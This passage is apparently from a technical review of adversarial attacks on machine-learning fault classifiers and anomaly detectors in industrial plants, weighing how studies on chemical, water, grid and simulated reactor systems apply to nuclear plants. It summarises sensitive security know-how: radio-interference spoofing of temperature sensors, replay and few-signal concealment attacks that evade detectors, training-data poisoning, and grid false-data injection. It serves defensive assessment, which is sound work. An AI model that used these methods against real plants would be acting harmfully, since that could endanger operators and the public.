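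The new frequency method wasn't always the strongest attack. When any misclassification counted as success and the substitute model closely resembled the target, plain projected gradient descent sometimes reduced the F1 score on the Dongguk data to zero, while the frequency method left it above 0.3. The method is "black-box" in that the attacker doesn't need to know the target network, but it still requires labelled recordings of every state of the machine.

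Newer machinery models change what an attacker would target, but they have so far added little evidence about resistance to attacks. *Physics-Informed Multi-Scale Network with Loss-Guided Curriculum Learning for Robust Fault Diagnosis* reports more than 98% accuracy with interference about two and a half times as energetic as the signal, but random interference does not test resistance to deliberate attacks. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a single model meant for many kinds of machine. None of the attack studies above tested a model of this kind. If many plants adapted the same published model, an attacker could start from it too and would have a substitute that closely resembled every target. Attacks carried over best when the substitute and target were similar in this way.

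### Disturbing a real ventilator

All of these attacks altered stored data. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) instead disturbed a working ventilator at a fibre factory in northern Greece during planned production stops. They shifted its vibration sensor slightly, loosened a motor mounting, fitted a bearing off-centre, loosened a bearing cover and attached a small magnet to the fan wheel. Four networks, trained earlier to recognise normal running and three faults, then diagnosed the machine from its vibration, speed, temperature and motor current.

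The most accurate network classified 89% of the readings with the magnet as an unbalanced fan wheel, 67% of those with the loose mounting as a cracked support, and 61% of those with the loose cover as a bearing fault. It classified 69% of the readings with the off-centre bearing as normal. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues treat each of these results as confusion and score the networks by how strongly they favour one answer. This network had the best score of the four, about 67%.

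Several of these diagnoses look reasonable, though. A magnet on one side of a fan wheel does unbalance it, so "unbalanced" is close to correct. The off-centre bearing is more worrying, because the machine had a real defect and the network mostly missed it. Only the shifted sensor counts as sensor spoofing, since it changed the reading and not the machine. In that case, the network correctly classified the machine as "normal" half of the time and reported nonexistent faults the other half, most often a cracked support. Moving one sensor slightly therefore caused frequent false alarms and required no knowledge of the network.

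As a defence, they kept the network's learned features and trained a new final classifier on labelled data from the disturbances. With random forests, this classifier reached 96.5% accuracy. It had seen the same five disturbances in training, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on a new one. The study also covers only one ventilator and one training run per classifier, because repeating the interventions would have disrupted production.

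Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues misleadingly write that adversarial training had a limited effect against white-box attacks in the earlier benchmark. Pozdnyakov and colleagues' figures show that accuracy with adversarial training stayed above 70% against all of those attacks. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues also describe a 2025 successor to the benchmark by Shaik and others, who again used the Tennessee Eastman Process and made recurrent networks mistake one fault for another with both white-box and black-box attacks.

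### What carries over to a reactor

The networks' sensitivity to small, well-chosen input changes is the finding that carries over best to nuclear plants, since nothing about a reactor makes the same recurrent or convolutional designs more robust. The reported percentages transfer much less well, because they depend on how distinct the faults are and on what the attacker is allowed to change.

Major reactor accidents change many signals by large amounts, so a classifier should have more margin on them than on the faintest faults in the chemical benchmark. Those faint faults are more like the smaller disturbances covered by a plant's many abnormal operating procedures, or the first minutes of a small tube rupture.

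The attacks on whole windows also gave the attacker more freedom than an attacker would have in a live plant. Pozdnyakov and colleagues' networks read overlapping windows, so each reading appears in up to 32 of them. The attacks calculate a separate change for each window, so the same reading can have a different false value in each one. In a plant's data stream, each reading arrives once, and an attacker would have to choose its false value before knowing the readings that follow, unless the attacker controlled the classifier's memory.

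The experiments also did not require the altered signals to be consistent with the plant's physics. The chemical attacks could even alter the controllers' settings, which the controllers already store. The steel-plate data include both the area of a defect and the logarithm of that area, so changing only one gives a combination of values that no real plate could have.

However, consistency checks would not stop the smallest attacks. Suppose a detector predicts each of the 52 signals to within 0.1 standard deviations and sums the scaled, squared residuals over 32 readings. In normal operation, the total averages 1,664 with a standard deviation of 58. An attack at ε = 0.015 would raise the average to about 1,701, an increase of less than one standard deviation and too small to notice, yet attacks of that size cut accuracy to between 50% and 71%. At ε = 0.06, the average would rise to about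 2,263, which the detector would easily catch. A good check therefore limits an attacker to small changes, but the classifier still has to withstand those by itself.

A reactor's redundant sensors give it an advantage over the benchmark, which supplies only one value per signal and so has no duplicate readings to compare. This helps only if the diagnosis software receives the separate readings instead of a single combined value.

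The experiments on stored data also left the chemical plant's controllers working with the true readings, so they represent an attacker who alters readings between the plant's data system and the diagnosis software. This is a reasonable model of a threat to KAERI's operator support system, but not of physical spoofing of a sensor that also feeds a controller, because the controller would respond to the false value and change the plant's state.

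Access to data may be the largest difference between these experiments and an attack on a reactor's classifier. Anyone can download the chemical and bearing benchmarks, and the black-box attacks relied on a substitute trained on the same data or on the target's outputs. An outsider targeting a reactor would probably have to train the substitute on data from a different simulator. Lee and Kim's ordinary network transferred badly between two reactor simulators, so such a substitute might not match the target's behavior well. An insider or supplier with the original training data would avoid this problem.

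## Spoofing experiments in water and power systems

An attacker who cannot reach a plant's data may still get close to one of its sensors. Researchers have made real sensors misread by exposing them to radio interference, sound or light. Others have assumed the attacker has access to the data network and measured how many readings the attacker must falsify before a learned anomaly detector stops raising alarms. Much of this network-based work uses model water systems. A study of an electricity grid makes the most careful case that such attacks are harder than they look.

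### Making a sensor misread

Many sensors produce a tiny voltage, which an amplifier enlarges before the electronics turn it into a number. The wires leading to the amplifier also act as antennas. Filters are supposed to remove the radio interference the wires pick up, but some gets through, and the amplifier can convert it into a steady extra voltage. With a temperature sensor, the electronics then read that voltage as a change in temperature.

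In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used this effect on a range of temperature sensors. From three metres away, interference lowered the reading of an unshielded thermocouple, a sensor made of two joined metals, by about 56 °C. At very close range, the reading fell by about 909 °C. For a sensor starting near room temperature, such a drop would put the reading far below absolute zero, and even a crude range check would reject it. The 56 °C error is more dangerous because it is believable. The researchers could also control a shielded thermocouple's reading closely enough to spell "HI" on a chart of temperature against time.

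Resistance sensors, which contain a metal whose resistance rises with temperature, were less affected in one circuit. Interference caused a stable change only when it was fed directly into the terminals, not when it was sent through the air. But interference from two metres away caused errors of up to 32.9 °C in a consumer temperature controller with the same type of sensor, so the circuit and its enclosure seem to matter more than the type of sensor.

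In a spoofing test on an infant incubator, Tu and colleagues heated the cabin to 38.5 °C or cooled it to 29 °C without setting off any alarm. One alarm compared the measured skin temperature with the set temperature, but the incubator's own controller kept the two close by heating or cooling the real air. A separate air sensor would have raised an alarm above 38.5 °C, which limited the heating. No alarm covered low temperatures, so the cabin could cool almost to room temperature.

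Shielding reduced the problem but did not remove it, because interference can enter metal cases through openings for displays, cables and ventilation. A well-shielded industrial test chamber misread by only about 3 °C at close range, while the incubator's skin sensor misread by up to 58 °C, but the two devices differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to shielding alone. Comparing sensors did not help in the chamber, because the readings from its two thermocouples shifted in much the same way, even though they were in different places and one was behind an extra metal panel.

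As a defence, Tu and colleagues propose a circuit that detects the interference itself, and their prototype picked up a test signal from three metres away. Such a circuit could help distinguish a spoofed thermocouple from a worn one, although ordinary radio use nearby could cause a false alarm.

There is less evidence on pressure sensors. Cesbron Lavau, Suhrke and Knott (2023), in *Susceptibility of Commercial-Off-The-Shelf Sensors to IEMI using Pulse Modulated Signals*, tested a chip that measures air pressure and temperature. Steady electromagnetic interference raised its temperature reading by up to 50 °C, while pulsed interference changed it by no more than 2–3 °C. The pressure reading changed too. The chip sent some false values without an error code, so a user would have had no warning, but at other settings it reported errors or needed a restart.

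Sound and light can also affect pressure sensors. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), researchers used sound hidden in music to spoof the sensors that help keep contaminated air inside hospital isolation rooms. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey, describes radio interference that falsified an inflation pump's pressure reading, which changed how the pump operated. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), includes laser light as a means of attack. It gives 7.7 metres as the longest range at which researchers have used sound against sensors not designed to detect it.

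These tests used pressure sensors for rooms, in a pump and on a bare circuit board. They did not measure the effect on a pressure transmitter in a sealed metal housing at a power plant, where an attacker would also have to get within range. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in a later survey also titled *SoK*, agree that metal enclosures and good grounding generally make attacks harder. But after reviewing more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference, they conclude that security researchers overestimate the protection that ordinary electromagnetic compatibility standards provide. Attack demonstrations greatly outnumber analyses of defences, and many proposed defences have not been validated experimentally.

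Some spoofed readings look exactly like ordinary calibration errors. *Assault and Battery* (2023) reports tests on current sensors for vehicle chargers and solar inverters in which interference added a constant error to one sensor's reading, whatever the true current was. This error is the bias b in Naimi and colleagues' equation for a faulty sensor. A controller that relies on such a sensor corrects for a deviation that does not exist and pushes the real voltage or current away from its target.

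Counterfeit instruments may also produce false readings. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a 2014 warning from the manufacturer Yokogawa about counterfeit transmitters carrying its logo. Nuclear plants and waterworks use the type of transmitter that was counterfeited. The warning was about fakes on sale, not an attack, but it shows that protecting a sensor includes purchasing and acceptance checks.

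### Hiding a disturbance in a water network

Interference affects one instrument, or a few close together, but an attacker inside the data network could alter many readings at once, perhaps to hide a disturbance already under way in the physical process. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how well this works on two water systems. BATADAL is a simulated distribution network with 43 signals and 14 staged disturbances. WADI is a real network of tanks, pumps and valves built for research in Singapore, from which they used 82 signals and 15 disturbances.

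Their detector was an autoencoder trained on normal operation. It raised an alarm when the average squared residual over all n signals, smoothed over several readings, exceeded a threshold θ:

(1/n) Σ rᵢ² > θ

They measured its recall, the share of disturbed readings it flagged. Without concealment, recall was only 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. The table shows how far each kind of concealment lowered recall. In the last four rows, the attacker could alter only the signals that pass through one of the network's local controllers.

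| Signals the attacker can alter | Method | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One controller's | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's | Black-box, reading all signals | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| One controller's | Black-box, reading only those signals | 0.39 | 0.45 |

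When the attacker controlled every signal, a simple replay hid the disturbances at least as well as the more elaborate methods and required no knowledge of the detector. Replaying only some signals could make the attack easier to detect, because the replayed signals no longer agreed with the live ones. On BATADAL, when Erba and colleagues chose which signals to replay, the detector's recall rose above 0.60 and fell only once the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 signals.

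Replay attacks can lower a detector's recall even when the attacker controls only some of the signals. In experiments by Erba and colleagues, replaying three or more well-chosen signals lowered recall on WADI, and replaying one controller's signals lowered it to 0.36 even on BATADAL. They conclude that a replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the signals, but these results do not support that as a general rule.

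The white-box attacker, who knew the detector and its threshold, needed very few signals. Altering 4 of WADI's 82 was enough to reduce recall from 0.68 to 0.12, and altering 15 worked as well as altering all of them. An invented example shows why. Suppose a disturbance raises the squared residual of four signals to 20 while the other 78 stay at 1. The average is then

(4 × 20 + 78 × 1) / 82 ≈ 1.9

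With a threshold of 1.5, the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker makes just those four signals look normal, the average returns to 1 and the alarm stops. The other 78 signals do not trigger the alarm, because the disturbance hardly affected them.

The black-box attacker did not know the detector, but had recorded normal operation and trained a separate autoencoder on the recording. This autoencoder changed each disturbed reading to look more normal. Training it on 5% of the WADI recording, about 16 hours, was enough to lower the detector's recall to 0.24. Training on the full recording lowered recall only to 0.31, so differences of this size may be due to chance in training. False data prepared this way on BATADAL also misled a recurrent and a convolutional detector.

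Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the Singapore test network and staged five disturbances. It detected four when they were not concealed and none when they were concealed with either the white-box or the black-box method. The disturbances were physical, but software simulated the falsified readings, and the attacker had access to every signal. The experiment shows that an attacker could calculate convincing false readings fast enough to evade a live detector, but it did not test how hard it would be to get into the network.

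Adversarial training, the strongest defence in the chemical-plant benchmark, is hard to apply to these detectors because they are trained only on data from normal operation. Erba and colleagues also assumed that the control centre only monitors the system passively. A control centre that used watermarking, for example, would be harder to deceive with a recording.

### Poisoning and evasion in a simulated treatment plant

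In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (2025), Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University attacked models that monitor a simulated plant for chlorinating drinking water. The models are classifiers, despite the title's reference to anomaly detection, because they learned from labelled examples of both normal operation and tampering. Each model used four measurements.

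On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a small neural network scored 0.99 before any attack, a support vector machine (which separates two classes with the widest possible margin) scored 0.80, and logistic regression, a simple linear model, scored 0.76. An attack using the fast gradient sign method lowered the neural network's score to 0.74 and logistic regression's to 0.42, which is worse than chance. An attack that concentrates on the most influential inputs lowered the neural network's score to 0.72 and logistic regression's to 0.70.

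The model has only four inputs, though, so each one supplies a quarter of its data. The result is therefore little help in predicting whether changing a few signals would mislead a model with hundreds of inputs.

Moradpoor and colleagues also poisoned the training data of the two simpler models by swapping "normal" and "attack" labels on up to 70% of the examples. Random swaps did little damage until about half the labels were wrong, because before that point most examples of any given situation still had the right label. When they instead swapped the labels of the examples furthest from the model's dividing line, far fewer swaps caused damage, and the models missed more attacks.

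A developer can find poisoning on this scale by checking labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random check of 44 examples has a 99% chance of finding at least one error, regardless of which labels the attacker changed. The check requires a trustworthy record of what each example really was, such as the simulator's log. Moradpoor and colleagues tested no defences. They describe work by Kravchik and others, who poisoned neural detectors for SWaT, a physical water-treatment test plant.

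### The case that such attacks ask too much

Song, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*, argue that researchers have borrowed assumptions from image recognition that may be too demanding for a power grid. An attacker can look at a road in advance and design a sticker to mislead a car's camera, but nobody can predict exactly how a grid's voltages will move after a fault.

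They studied a neural network that decides whether a grid will recover from a fault. Its input is one second of voltage readings from all 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, in a standard simulated model of the New England grid. The network was 99.5% accurate. They then asked which of four things each of six attacks needs:

- live access to read the true voltages
- the ability to change voltages, and at how many buses
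- knowledge of the network's internal weights
- the data used to train it

Song and colleagues give most weight to the first two. An attacker can steal a model or training data once and study it at leisure, but must be able to read and change the voltages when the fault occurs.

The attacks' effect depended heavily on how many of the 39 buses the attacker controlled. With 15, no attack reduced accuracy below 84%. With 20, the one-step gradient attack reduced it to 45.5%, about the same as with all 39. Random changes to every bus, within the same limits, left accuracy at 99.3%. Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control roughly half of the buses.

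Some attacks that work well on images did badly here. The Carlini and Wagner attack was effective only with all 39 buses and failed almost completely when prepared on a substitute network. With 25 buses or fewer, DeepFool needed average changes of at least 27% of the normal voltage, and more than 200% in the hardest case.

Timing is an even greater obstacle. In four of the six attacks, the attacker calculates a separate change for each second of data. This requires collecting the full second of data from every bus and substituting the altered version before the network processes it. An attacker interfering with the sensors cannot do this, because the readings have already left the sensors by the time the change can be calculated. Someone with enough access inside the control centre could do it, but could more easily falsify the network's output.

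The other two attacks avoid this problem by using a prepared pattern that misleads the network on most inputs, so they don't need live voltage readings. Attacking about half of the buses this way reduced accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Song and colleagues consider only these two attacks a credible threat. After adversarial training, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, and accuracy on clean data fell by only about one point. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, which has many faint faults, similar protection lowered one network's accuracy by 13 points.

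The study set generous limits for the attacker, allowing each voltage reading to change by up to 20% of its normal value, although a grid counts as recovered only when voltages return to within 10% of normal. A healthy voltage could therefore appear well outside the healthy range. Attacks still needed about half of the buses, which strengthens the sceptical case.

This criticism applies to the experiment by Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022) in *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*. Their attacker knew the whole classifier and altered the summary numbers it calculates from voltage signals, rather than the signals themselves. Accuracy fell from 71% to 16% for fault location and from 46% to about 5% for fault type, far more than under random noise. They did not test whether any real voltage signal could produce the altered numbers.

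### Why a few signals are sometimes enough

Attacks limited to a few signals are the best counter to Song and colleagues' rule. Erba and colleagues needed only 4 of 82 signals, and they calculated the false readings as the true ones arrived. Zhuo and colleagues altered a single signal and changed the diagnosis in more than a third of correctly classified chemical-plant samples. Researchers have also tried sparse attacks on surrogate models of reactors.

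Song and colleagues' figure of one half may also be too high for their own grid. For each number of buses, they always altered the same set and did not search for the most influential ones. There are more than 635 million ways to choose 10 buses out of 39, and some of those sets might work much better than the one they tried.

The results also differ because some events disturb more readings than others. When a grid becomes unstable, voltages fall at many buses, so an attacker who falsifies the readings at ten of them leaves many others that still show the problem. In a water network, opening one valve may disturb only a few nearby readings, and falsifying those can hide it. A large break in a reactor's primary circuit resembles the grid case because it changes many signals. A small tube rupture is more like the water case in its first minutes, when the clearest signs may be the reading on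 one radiation monitor and a slight mismatch in flow.

### Access, knowledge and physical checks

The share of sensors an attacker controls depends on both the number of sensors and the route their data take. If all readings pass through one plant information system, as in KAERI's design, an attacker who controls that system controls everything the diagnosis model receives. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with that kind of access could carry out a replay attack simply by copying old data. Sending some readings to the detector by a separate route would prevent this.

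Knowledge of the model mattered less consistently. For an attacker with one controller's signals, it made a large difference on WADI but none on BATADAL. In the grid study, four of the six attacks still worked when the attacker had to prepare them on a substitute model, so keeping the model secret gave little protection there, as in the chemical-plant benchmark.

Moradpoor and colleagues describe a study by Maiti and others that tested nine physical checks based on the design of the SWaT plant. Attacks could not make these checks raise false alarms, but the checks also failed to detect the attacks.

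Power grids offer a clear example of what such a check can guarantee. Operators estimate the state of the grid, s, from a list of measurements z using a known matrix H, so that z ≈ Hs. They then look at the residual, z − Hŝ, where ŝ is the estimate. Song and colleagues compare their prepared attacks with one that Yao Liu, Ning and Reiter published in 2009, which adds false data of the form a = Hc. The estimate then shifts by c, and the residual does not change:

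(z + Hc) − H(ŝ + c) = z − Hŝ

The attacker must know H and be able to alter every measurement for which Hc is nonzero. As with the learned check that Ma and colleagues analysed, an attacker who controls enough measurements can always find a change that goes undetected. Defenders can block the attack by protecting enough measurements to determine the grid's full state. If that state consists of 40 unknown quantities and 40 protected measurements determine them all, the only c that leaves those measurements unchanged is zero, so no false data of this kind can get through. This guarantee holds only where the linear model does, and a reactor in a transient may depart from that model.

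## Attack experiments on nuclear models in simulation

Researchers appear to have attacked models of nuclear plants far less often than chemical and machinery benchmarks. Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2024) review work on attacks and defences across the nuclear industry in *Resilient Machine Learning*, and argue that tests must cover both the model and its data. Three studies come close to doing this, each with different targets. KAERI's target is a fault classifier, the diagnosis module of its operator support system. Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology attacked a malfunction detector, a transient classifier and a forecaster. A University of Illinois group attacked four surrogate models of a heat exchanger. Only the KAERI module identifies specific accidents, and KAERI has published a plan for attacking it but no success rates.

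### KAERI's plan for its diagnosis module

Chae and colleagues plan two kinds of black-box evasion attack. A threshold attack searches for the smallest change to the input that produces one particular wrong diagnosis, such as a loss-of-coolant accident in place of a tube rupture. A boundary attack succeeds with any wrong diagnosis. It starts from an input altered so heavily that the model misdiagnoses it, then shrinks the alteration step by step while keeping the diagnosis wrong.

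A boundary attack uses only the model's final diagnosis, but it requires many trial inputs. On the live system, these would keep changing the diagnosis on the operators' screen, so a realistic attacker would want a private copy of the model. An attacker with a copy may well have its weights too, which makes it harder to justify leaving white-box attacks out of the plan.

The plan also includes a backdoor, because poisoned data would have to pass the checks in the software's supply chain. In Chae and colleagues' formula, the poisoned examples have false labels, so an inspector would find the mismatch by comparing them with the simulator's log. The method they cite, by Saha and others, is harder to detect because the poisoned examples keep their correct labels and the trigger pattern stays hidden until the attacker uses it.

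They intend to test three defences. One is adversarial training, and the other two change the training data or labels without using an attack. Label smoothing replaces a label y, which is 1 for the right accident and 0 for the others, with

yₛ = (1 − α)y + α/K

where K is the number of accidents and α is a small constant. With three accidents and α = 0.1, the right one gets 0.933 and the others 0.033 each. This discourages the confident wrong diagnoses that most worry the group. But a boundary attack ignores confidence, so smoothing helps against it only if it also moves the boundaries between diagnoses.

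Mix-up blends pairs of examples and their labels in the same proportion:

x′ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and y′ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The model's output should then change more gradually between one accident and another. However, accident records may not blend well. For example, an equal mix of a run with an early scram and one with a late scram shows the power falling in two steps, which happens in neither run.

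The only results so far come from a pilot analysis of which inputs the module relies on. The analysis used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a diagnosis and works backwards through the network to give each signal at each moment a share of that score. The shares were fairly even for a loss-of-coolant accident, with some local peaks, and varied more over time for a tube rupture. An excess steam demand event, in which the secondary circuit draws too much steam, had one prominent peak, which Chae and colleagues regard as a particularly vulnerable point.

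A signal's relevance to a model's output does not measure how vulnerable the model is to changes in that signal. In a linear model, signal i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the score, while an attacker who shifts it by ε changes the score by wᵢε. When inputs are measured from their averages, a signal at its average value has xᵢ = 0 and therefore no relevance, however large its weight. Defenders who protected only the signals with high relevance could leave exposed another signal that is equally useful to an attacker.

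Chae and colleagues conclude that their study highlighted the feasibility of inducing misdiagnosis. However, they don't report success rates, the sizes of the changes, or accuracy with or without the defences, and their abstract describes the findings as still to come. No attack results seem to have followed. An earlier paper, Chae and Koo (2023), *Assessing Vulnerability of Nuclear AI using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty in their own weights, as a defence. Shin, Kim and Koo (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Nuclear Power Plant Fault Diagnosis Using Adversarial Debiasing*, study a fault classifier, but they use "adversarial" to describe a training method that discourages reliance on accidental patterns in the data.

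One reason for the lack of results may be that KAERI's engineers do not consider the threat urgent. In *Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Models for Supporting Nuclear Plant Operations*, Park and Koo (2024) judge attacks on such models very unlikely because plant networks are closed. They still recommend considering defences, since a malfunctioning model could cause operators to make mistakes.

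### Corrupted training data on a reactor simulator

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) reports experiments on a simulated pressurised water reactor connected to real control hardware. The attacks targeted models in a prototype autonomous control system, which would act on the plant rather than only advise its operators.

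The malfunction detector is an anomaly detector that reconstructs 70 plant signals. The classifier only distinguishes steady operation from a transient and does not name faults. The forecaster predicts seven signals from one steam generator. The researchers built two versions of each model, one tuned by hand and one tuned with automated machine learning, software that tries many designs and settings and keeps the best. The automatically tuned forecaster was much more accurate on clean data but took 20 hours to train, compared with 15 minutes for the hand-tuned one.

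Spirito and Lamb assumed an insider with access to the control system's network and a thorough knowledge of its design. The insider set one signal in the stored training data to a constant, extreme value and waited for the models to retrain. This was data poisoning without a backdoor, because the experiment used no trigger and the retrained forecaster made errors on ordinary inputs. Spirito and Lamb call the attack a trojan, a term that usually means a backdoor.

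The corruption barely affected the malfunction detector or the transient classifier, although the report gives no figures for either. The corrupted signal was only one of the detector's 70. The classifier would have learned in training to rely on other signals, because a signal that never changes carries no information. The forecaster had to learn how the steam generator's signals move together, and the corruption broke those relations.

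During transients, the hand-tuned forecaster's mean absolute error rose from 0.1992 to 5.0167, and the automatically tuned one's from 0.0138 to 7.1770 (the report gives no units). In the same transient, the hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow and the automatically tuned one too much, by 210 kilograms a second. The control system might then overfill the steam generator or let it run dry, while the malfunction detector reported nothing wrong. An attacker could not have relied on causing a particular one of these outcomes, because the same corruption pushed the two forecasters' predictions in opposite directions.

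Spirito and Lamb conclude that the hand-tuned and automatic approaches are similarly resilient and that neither is inherently more secure. Yet they also describe the automatic forecaster as notably more susceptible to corrupted training data. Its error grew about 520-fold, compared with 25-fold for the hand-tuned model, mostly because it started with such a small error. After the attack, its error was about 1.4 times that of the hand-tuned model. The experiment tested only one corruption on one pair of forecasters, so it cannot show that the approaches are equally resilient and is weak evidence that automatic tuning is worse.

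Confusingly, they rate training-data attacks as high risk for the hand-tuned models but not for the automatic ones, although the automatic forecaster had the larger error. They argue that the automatic system would set off the safety systems and scram the reactor before serious damage occurred, but this argument concerns the plant's protection rather than the model's resilience.

After the attack, the automatic forecaster's error on its training data was only 0.0974, because it had learned the corrupted data fairly well. A developer who tested it on other data from the same store would have seen a similarly small error and missed the much larger one on genuine transients. However, 0.0974 is eight times the training error before the attack, so anyone who had kept the old score should have been suspicious. Spirito and Lamb recommend offline backups of the models and training data. Testing every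 retrained model on a clean record from such a backup would have exposed the problem, as would a simple check for signals that never vary.

They also falsified a live reading during steady operation, which caused an unnecessary reactor shutdown. They consider attacks on live data the greatest risk for both versions of the system. They rank altering the models lower, because it takes specialised knowledge and the next retraining tends to overwrite the change.

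The study counts 18 attacks, applying three kinds of attack to two versions of each of three models, but reports errors before and after the attack only for the poisoned forecasters. It also discusses adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker's inputs make a model perform a task it was not built for. Its example only adds small random noise to a model's input, and the study gives no results for it.

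Spirito and Lamb expect the plant's safety systems to contain the effects of a poisoned forecaster. Relief valves and emergency injection would compensate for the control system's bad decisions, and another steam generator could take over from the affected one. An attacker would also have to disable safety systems to cause departure from nucleate boiling, in which steam blankets the fuel and stops heat from escaping properly. They consider a shutdown followed by an investigation the most plausible outcome, and also call it the best case. They base these conclusions on the plant's design and do not report testing them in a simulated accident.

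### Four surrogates with the same accuracy

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four surrogate models that approximate a physics code. The code calculates the flow through a type of heat exchanger considered for advanced reactors. The surrogates do not detect or identify faults. Each takes 102 inputs, two for the incoming fluid and 100 for the heat entering along the wall, and returns the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points.

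The attacker is black-box and can change 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. A search program keeps a pool of candidate changes and repeatedly combines the better ones, using only the surrogate's output. It can replace an input with any value within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. The replacement is therefore an ordinary value by that measure, but the change can be large. For example, an input could move from 1.7 standard deviations below average to one above.

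An attack succeeds if it moves the prediction far enough from the surrogate's own prediction for the unaltered input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ > 30%

The table shows the average error on clean data and the share of 310 test samples for which the search found a successful attack.

| Surrogate | Clean error | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% |
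| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

The models' accuracy on clean inputs is almost no guide to how vulnerable they are to attack. Their clean errors differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, yet attacks that changed three inputs succeeded seven times as often on S-DeepONet as on MIMONet. The ranking also depends on how many inputs the attacker can change, since POD-DeepONet is the easiest to mislead through one input and the hardest through ten.

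Attack success depends just as much on the threshold. At a 10% threshold, changing one input was enough for an attack to succeed on every sample for three of the models and on 87% of samples for NOMAD. At 40%, no attack succeeded on MIMONet or POD-DeepONet, even with ten inputs changed, but changing three inputs was still enough on 77.7% of samples for S-DeepONet.

### How many inputs matter

To explain the differences, Roy and colleagues measure how strongly the whole output responds to each input. Call this sensitivity sᵢ for input i. The effective perturbation dimension is

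d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

d_eff estimates how many inputs substantially affect the output. It is 1 if only one input has any effect and 102 if all 102 inputs have equal effects. For two inputs with sensitivities of 3 and 1, it is 16/10, or 1.6, because the first affects the output more than the second.

The measured values are about 1.0 for POD-DeepONet, 4.4 for S-DeepONet, 31.3 for NOMAD and 31.9 for MIMONet. POD-DeepONet is far from the weakest model once an attacker can change three inputs, even though a low value should help an attacker who can reach only a few. Roy and colleagues attribute this to its low average sensitivity and to its use of 32 fixed patterns to build every prediction, which limits how wrong the prediction can be.

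The low average partly reflects the same concentration, because 101 inputs that hardly matter pull it down. The limit on POD-DeepONet's output may not explain much, since the largest error was 37.0% on that model and only 38.3% on MIMONet, which has no such limit.

A rough calculation from the published figures explains most of the pattern. Suppose each model had exactly d_eff equally sensitive inputs and ignored the rest. Multiplying the model's average sensitivity by 102, the number of inputs, gives its total sensitivity, and dividing that by d_eff gives the sensitivity of each input that matters. If the effects add up, the attack's effect grows by that amount with each sensitive input altered, up to d_eff inputs. The table gives the result in arbitrary units.

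| Surrogate | d_eff | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 7 | 22 | 73 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 7 | 21 | 72 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 19 | 56 | 82 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

In the calculation, as in the experiment, POD-DeepONet is the most vulnerable model when the attacker can change one input, S-DeepONet is the most vulnerable with three, and POD-DeepONet is the least vulnerable with ten. POD-DeepONet has only one important input, so changing more adds little damage. S-DeepONet has enough important inputs that changing a second and third adds much more. In NOMAD and MIMONet, influence is spread across so many inputs that changing a few does little, although changing many could do more damage than in either of the other models. The calculation does not explain why NOMAD was so much easier to attack than MIMONet with five or ten inputs.

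These differences come from the design of the networks. S-DeepONet processes the 100 wall values in sequence with a recurrent network, and the last few have the most influence on what it retains. Training for accuracy on clean data does not penalise a model for depending heavily on a few inputs, so a developer has to measure that dependence separately. Calculating d_eff requires the model's gradients, which a developer has.

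As in the chemical-plant benchmark, testing with one kind of attack is not enough to establish that a model is robust. In a direct comparison on S-DeepONet with three inputs, projected gradient descent succeeded 6% of the time and the gradient-free search 94%. On NOMAD with ten inputs, the gradient attack did better, succeeding 82% of the time against 66% for the search.

### What the 30% error means

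The success criterion compares the surrogate's new prediction with its old one, not with how the heat exchanger would behave under the altered conditions. If an attacker changed the speed of the incoming fluid from 4.0 to 4.75 metres a second, and the velocities inside rose in proportion, they would increase by about 19%. A perfect surrogate would predict this increase, and the study would record it as an error of about 19%.

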